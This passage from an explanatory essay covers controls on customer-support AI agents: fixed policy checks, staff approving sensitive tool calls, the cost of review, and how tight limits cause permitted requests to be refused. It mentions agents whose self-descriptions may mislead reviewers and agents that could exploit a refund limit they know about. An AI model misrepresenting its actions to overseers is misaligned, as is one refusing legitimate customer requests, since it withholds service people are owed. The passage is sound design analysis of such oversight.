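Some rules are also hard to define exactly. *PROBE* (2026) uses an invented flight-booking assistant with 20 policies, and the researchers could write 16 of them as fixed checks. The other four required the assistant to mention premium options, suggest a return flight, get explicit confirmation before a change, and keep internal pricing confidential. The proportion could be quite different at another company. Changing the interface can sometimes remove the need for judgement. For example, if customers confirm a change by pressing a button, software doesn't have to decide whether "fine, whatever" counts as consent, which it can't do reliably.

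### Human approval and the case against tight limits

A company can also have staff approve sensitive actions. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that pauses after the agent has chosen its tool calls but before a sensitive one runs, so the reviewer can inspect the actual request instead of the agent's description of it. Staff can ask for documents, notice an odd story and make exceptions, but the information they are shown can also mislead them.

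Having employees approve every request would be expensive. If each of the 2,000 daily requests for a refund or account change took three minutes, the telephone company would need 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 full-time employees. If the software settled nine in ten by checking records, employees would spend ten hours a day on the remaining 200. Customers who asked in the evening might still wait until the next morning.

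Approval also becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. *Sapien* (2026) returns each refusal to the agent, which can then correct itself, so a person doesn't have to handle it. For a support assistant, the refusal should not mention the 30-pound limit, because that would put the limit back in the assistant's context.

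A company can use the amount at stake to decide which requests an employee should review. If an employee costs 20 pounds an hour, a three-minute review costs one pound. For a 15-pound refund, the review pays for itself only if it prevents an improper payment in more than one case in 15, and few companies have that many dishonest customers. For a 200-pound refund, the threshold is one case in 200. The company may therefore lose less money by paying small refunds without review, even if some go to liars, and the annual limit caps the loss on each account.

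The case against tight limits is that they remove much of the reason for using a language model. Zwerdling and colleagues describe language models as appealing because they are more flexible and easier to maintain than the business processes they replace, which experts had coded by hand. A company that writes detailed checks for every action has rebuilt part of what it meant to replace, and must update the checks whenever the policy changes. Customers with unusual problems, who most need flexibility, are also the most likely to be refused. With ToolGuard, the success rate on permitted changes halved, which suggests that these drawbacks can be severe.

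The objection is strongest for actions that depend on unforeseen circumstances. It is fairly weak for a late fee, because the checks fix only who gets the money and how much. A customer can still describe the problem in any words or language, and the model still has to work out which charge is meant, explain the bill and suggest what to do next. Structure can also reduce the need for an expensive model. In the 703 simulated support conversations in *Beyond IVR* (2026), agents followed company policy much better when software controlled the procedure, and GPT-4o mini with that control outperformed the larger GPT-4o without it.

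The company can also loosen the limits with experience. If staff approve nearly all requests of one kind, such as refunds for customers charged twice, the company can write a rule for that case and stop reviewing it. Refund requests that cite a hospital stay will probably either remain with staff or qualify for the same capped refund without proof.
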